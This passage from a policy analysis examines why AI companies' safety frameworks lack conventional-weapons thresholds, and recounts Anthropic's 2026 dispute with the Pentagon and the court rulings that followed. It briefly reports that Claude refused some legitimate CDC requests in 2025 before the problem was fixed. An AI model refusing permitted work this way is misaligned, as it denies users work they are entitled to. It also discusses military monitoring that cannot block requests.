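xAI came closest to a broader category. Its draft from February 2025 proposed measuring whether its model, Grok, would resist helping with "large-scale violence" and terrorism as well as weapons of mass destruction. Those words could cover a truck bomb or an attack with drones. But the tests it had in mind were for mass-destruction weapons and other catastrophic harm, and a broad phrase in a draft is a long way from a threshold.

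The most helpful comparison would be with a company that has permanently renounced military work and has the staff and money to test for a wide range of weapons, but none of the twelve companies meets both conditions. If such a company set a conventional-weapons threshold and its competitors didn't, the commercial explanation would look much stronger.

### Missiles and explosives on government lists

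China's government included missiles in a list of AI risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the country's internet regulator released in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the framework's warning about losing control over knowledge of "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The concern is that extremists and terrorists could get this knowledge from AI systems, and the framework recommends keeping sensitive data about those weapons out of training.

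The first version, from 2024, already contained the same rule about training data, including the part on missiles, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). China Daily attributes the underlying problem to broad datasets, which may contain basic knowledge about weapons.

The Chinese framework mentions missiles, but it is not a counterexample to the gap in company frameworks. It isn't binding, it doesn't describe a level of missile-building ability, and it doesn't tell developers to hold back a model that reaches one. It may also include missiles only because they deliver the other three kinds of weapon, as in the NATO definition that OpenAI used. None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison is Chinese, so the contrast is between a government document and private ones.

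It does weaken two of the explanations. Sheehan and Singer list Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors, and the Pentagon has long classed Huawei as a company that works with China's military. An interest in military sales evidently didn't keep missiles out of this state-led document. The remedy also avoids much of the measurement problem, because a developer can remove missile data without first working out how much the finished model would help. It would be less effective for drones, since a model can learn most of the relevant engineering from civilian material.

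American plans go further toward testing. The TRAINS Taskforce, which named conventional military capabilities as a subject in 2024, has continued to grow and had more than ten member agencies as of May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for assessing misuse for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or explosives development", according to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly describes evaluations that involve agencies specializing in CBRNE.

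So the governments of both leading AI powers list more types of weapons than the developers do. This counts against the state-authority explanation, because a developer that deferred to governments would have found them interested in conventional weapons. It also counts against a commercial explanation based on fear of offending the Pentagon, since the Pentagon belongs to a task force that wants to test for these capabilities.

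Neither point is decisive. The task force's goals include keeping America's lead in AI as well as preventing misuse, so officials may want to test military capabilities partly to use them. A government test can also stay secret and doesn't commit the company to anything. A developer that wanted to protect its defense business might welcome confidential testing by its customer and still oppose a public threshold.

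### Copying between frameworks

Developers may have left out conventional weapons because the frameworks they copied left them out. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic wrote that it hoped to offer an example that could inspire other companies. OpenAI's first framework credits other organizations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and encourages the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches.

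The people overlapped as well. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication before its release. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A small community with a shared interest in pandemics, nuclear war and runaway AI could produce the same list of risks at several companies even if nobody involved was thinking about defense contracts.

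Copying then makes an omission hard to correct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores most companies near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, compared with a median of 18%, but it would still lack a conventional-weapons threshold because no competitor has one.

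The omission of conventional weapons from all twelve frameworks is weaker evidence of a common cause if some companies followed others. Suppose each company that decided independently had an even chance of including them. If all twelve decided independently, the probability that every one would leave them out is ½¹², or 1 in 4,096. That result would need a common cause to explain it, and commercial incentives would be an obvious candidate. If only three decided independently and the others followed, the probability is 1 in 8, which is unremarkable. The number of independent decisions is unknown, but it's almost certainly closer to three than to twelve.

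Copying can't explain the first list, and companies clearly don't copy everything. Nor does it rule out a commercial motive, since a company might copy the omission innocently and then find it convenient.

The table compares the predictions of the four explanations, and of copying, with the evidence. It splits the commercial explanation in two because existing contracts and expected business lead to different predictions about dates.

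| Explanation | What it predicts | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial: existing contracts | The gap follows the first military business, and companies without such business have no gap | The gap came before the opening to military work at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Magic has the same gap |
| Commercial: expected business | The gap appears as companies prepare to sell to armed forces, they also avoid other abilities those customers want, and later revisions keep the gap | OpenAI changed its military policy 23 days after its first framework, and revisions kept the gap, but OpenAI set and enforced a cyber threshold |
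| State authority | Developers leave out abilities that governments lawfully buy, and governments want them to | Most frameworks cover cyberattack and five cover nuclear weapons, while American and Chinese officials list explosives or missiles as risks |
| Catastrophe focus | Developers choose risks by the scale of harm, whoever their customers are | Companies with and without defense business have similar lists, and OpenAI chose its first categories as warnings of catastrophe |
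| Measurement | Developers leave out what they can't test, and governments with the right experts take over the testing | An American task force plans such tests, but in 2023 OpenAI did not try on conventional weapons the simple method it used for CBRN |
| Copying | Lists look alike regardless of business, and gaps in the first ones persist | The common core is much the same everywhere and the gap has lasted, but some companies added risks of their own |

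## What Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows about incentives

In February 2026 Anthropic chose to keep two limits on the military's use of Claude, and lost the Pentagon as a customer as a result. The court fight that followed made both sides' emails and memos public. These documents are better evidence about a developer's incentives than the dates of frameworks and contracts.

### The Pentagon's demand

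American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms. The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human.

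Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the contract worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not these two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar language into all its AI contracts.

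From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The emails became public at the end of June. Constantin's *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (2026) concludes that the two men were arguing less about access to Claude than about who decides how the military uses AI.

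Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in surveillance, in ways existing law did not anticipate. He presented both limits as advice about how the models behave, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

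Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon's principle of lawful use. WFMD, a local radio station, quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he meant it, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and its real objection was to letting a supplier set limits at all.

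The dispute worsened in January, when an Anthropic executive asked a military contractor about Claude's role in the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software during a mission. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

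### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the district court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and none would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as a danger to national security, designating the company a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or treat Claude as essential, using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply it without limits.

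Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic answered that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

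The formal letter arrived on March 4. According to CTV News, no American company had publicly received this label before. Michael emailed Amodei the same morning about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

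In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's only concerns were its two exceptions. He offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The August ruling overturned the designation under only one of those laws.

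That 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She ruled that the designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier.

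The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under it. In April the court declined to suspend this second designation and described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the court upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one.

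Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had shown that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

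The courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing. Lin concluded that it was Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court's majority concluded that it was Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. If Lin is right, other developers might be safe negotiating their limits quietly, but if the majority is right, the limit itself is enough to get a company excluded.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive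 in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the designation under the 2018 law still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### The companies that took over the work

In early March, Claude was the only AI system running in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Its competitors replaced it within about seven months.

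OpenAI moved first, reaching a deal with the Pentagon for its classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The Pentagon already had agreements to use Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil. In May, it announced agreements with eight companies.

Constantin reported that, according to Michael, 90% of the classified AI work had left Anthropic by September 10. A day later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would soon follow and that the Pentagon was starting to use frontier models tuned for military work. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

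Anthropic's refusal therefore lost it the Pentagon as a customer, but didn't leave the Pentagon short of AI for long. It's harder to say whether the refusal prevented anything. OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on a "safety layer", but Amodei called it "safety theater" in a message to his staff. The heavily redacted extracts from OpenAI's contract don't show who was right.

If only one company adopted a threshold that restricted military customers, the result would probably be similar. The Pentagon would buy from a competitor without the threshold, and the company would lose the sale without making the capability less available. Even a developer that wants such a threshold therefore has a reason to wait until its competitors adopt one or a law requires it.

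Henderson pointed out in her dissent that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the defense secretary's demands and risking the label. The eight companies have seen what can happen after a refusal, and they now have more military business to lose.

### What people say about Anthropic's motives

Hegseth accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael similarly alleged that the company used the negotiations for public relations and wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

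Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The phone calls Michael described would have been a way to relax a limit. Still, a commander might reasonably dislike having to call a software company during an emergency, so the Pentagon's complaint has some basis. Thayer (2026) makes the complaint more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses.

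The two limits had been in Anthropic's terms for about two years before the dispute became public, so the company didn't invent them for publicity. They may still help its reputation with employees and some customers. But businesses mostly reacted with alarm at the time, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

In October 2025, before the dispute, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, meaning that it exaggerates AI's dangers to get rules that favor it. Amodei rejected what he called inaccurate claims about the company. The dispute doesn't fit Sacks's theory well, since Anthropic was defending terms in its own contract, and the government responded by expelling it from the market.

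In the message to staff, written on the day of the designation and later leaked, Amodei said the administration disfavored Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, not supporting Trump, and keeping its limits. A week later, he apologized for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

People less sympathetic to military AI can object that the limits are too narrow. In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such use would not have violated the company's limits. Those limits allow a great deal of help with conventional warfare as long as a human makes the final decision.

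### What Anthropic gave up and what it had already conceded

When Anthropic refused, it accepted losing a contract worth at most about 2% of its revenue, and it knew that Hegseth was threatening much more than the loss of that contract. So the simplest commercial explanation, that developers do whatever their military customers want, is wrong about at least one developer.

The same negotiations also support a milder commercial explanation. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions when the Pentagon asked. The ruling doesn't list them, so it's unclear whether they included a rule against designing weapons. But if Amodei's two exceptions were his only concerns, Anthropic wasn't insisting on any limits on help with missiles, munitions or human-operated drones. It may have conceded these points for money, or because it thinks armed forces should have this help. Amodei says he is proud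 of Anthropic's military work, and his offer to continue it at nominal cost suggests revenue wasn't his only reason.

The refusal is also weak evidence about capability thresholds, because Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that did not depend on test results. Nobody in the published record of the dispute proposed testing how well Claude can help people build weapons.

The safeguards in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, are more informative. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitoring only records a risk score, which Anthropic can't see, and can't block anything. Anthropic had therefore already exempted these customers from the main kind of safeguard that a conventional-weapons threshold would call for. Adding a threshold would have changed almost nothing for the Pentagon if it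 kept that exemption. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to restore real-time blocking, and the dispute doesn't show whether the company would be willing to do that.

### Too unreliable or too capable

Anthropic's stated reason for refusing autonomous weapons is that its models are not reliable enough for them, so the refusal should end once the models improve enough. This is nearly the opposite of the reason for a capability threshold, which adds safeguards because a model has become good enough to be dangerous, and so matters more as the model improves.

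The same test score can therefore be a reason for an army not to use a model and a reason for a safety framework to include a threshold for misuse by militias. Claude Opus 5, for example, hit a brightly colored parked vehicle in 80% of its simulated launches. At that rate, an army that launched 100 drones would miss with about 20, and some of the misses could kill bystanders. A responsible commander might consider that too unreliable, but a militia with cheap drones and no concern for bystanders might be satisfied with 80 hits. If a later model hit the vehicle 99.9% of the time, the commander's objection would mostly go away, while the danger from the militia would grow.

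Real targeting is harder than this example because a weapon that chooses its own targets also has to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Still, as in the example, each improvement in the models weakens Anthropic's reliability argument against autonomous weapons and strengthens the case for a conventional-weapons threshold. A company that relied only on the reliability argument would eventually have no limit left, just as its models became most useful for weapons.

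Anthropic also has reasons besides reliability for keeping the limits. It told the Pentagon that giving them up would contradict its "deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, including abuses of autonomous weapons. These objections could remain however much the models improve.

The limit on surveillance more closely resembles a capability threshold, since Amodei objected partly because AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible. Anthropic has tested how well its models can locate people, but it never added a threshold for this ability to its framework, even though it was willing to lose the Pentagon's business over how the military might use it. This makes it harder to infer from the missing conventional-weapons threshold that Anthropic wanted military revenue. The company may think of risks from governments as a matter for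 contracts.

### Lost revenue and government coercion

Much of what happened to Anthropic went beyond losing a sale. A private customer can cancel a contract or tell its suppliers not to use a certain product in the customer's own projects, but it can't order the whole government to stop buying from a company, forbid thousands of other firms to deal with that company, or threaten its leaders with prosecution.

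| Pressure on Anthropic | What it put at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation of the Pentagon's contract | At most $200 million over two years | The Pentagon canceled it |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Sales to the Pentagon and for contractors' work on its systems | In force, with a request for rehearing undecided on November 20 |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Sales for national security systems | Lin set it aside in August |
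| Trump's order to all agencies | Sales to civilian agencies | Lin ruled it illegal in August |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | Ordinary business with any company that also works for the military | Lin ruled it illegal in August |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Anthropic's power to set its own terms | Hegseth chose the designation instead |

Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon contract. Most of the possible loss would therefore come from the government's power over other customers.

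Some of the damage can outlast a court victory, because cautious companies do more than the law requires. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

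A developer that doesn't care about defense revenue can avoid the pressure to win military contracts by not selling to the military. It can't avoid government coercion so easily, because many of its ordinary customers are also military contractors. Fear of that coercion could therefore deter even this developer from adopting a conventional-weapons threshold. The harm it feared would still be commercial, but its motive would be to avoid punishment, not to win contracts.

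The September ruling makes this fear more reasonable. If training a model to behave a certain way can count as manipulating it, and good intentions are no defense, the government could make the same argument about safeguards that a developer adds after its model crosses a threshold. The judges' remarks at the May hearing also support this fear. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A published threshold would be both a limit and a public statement about danger, so it could provoke the government under either court's reading of the dispute.

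Even a minor problem caused by a safeguard can later be used against the company. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and there is no sign that the agency remained dissatisfied. The government's lawyers still brought up the incident repeatedly in the case.

A threshold that covered amateurs but exempted vetted military customers would probably carry less risk of punishment, since the Pentagon would have little to object to. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber tools under its own threshold and has remained a Pentagon supplier. Anthropic published its conventional-weapons tests and reported its new classifiers while the second designation was still in force, so any fear of the government did not stop it from measuring these abilities or blocking ordinary users.
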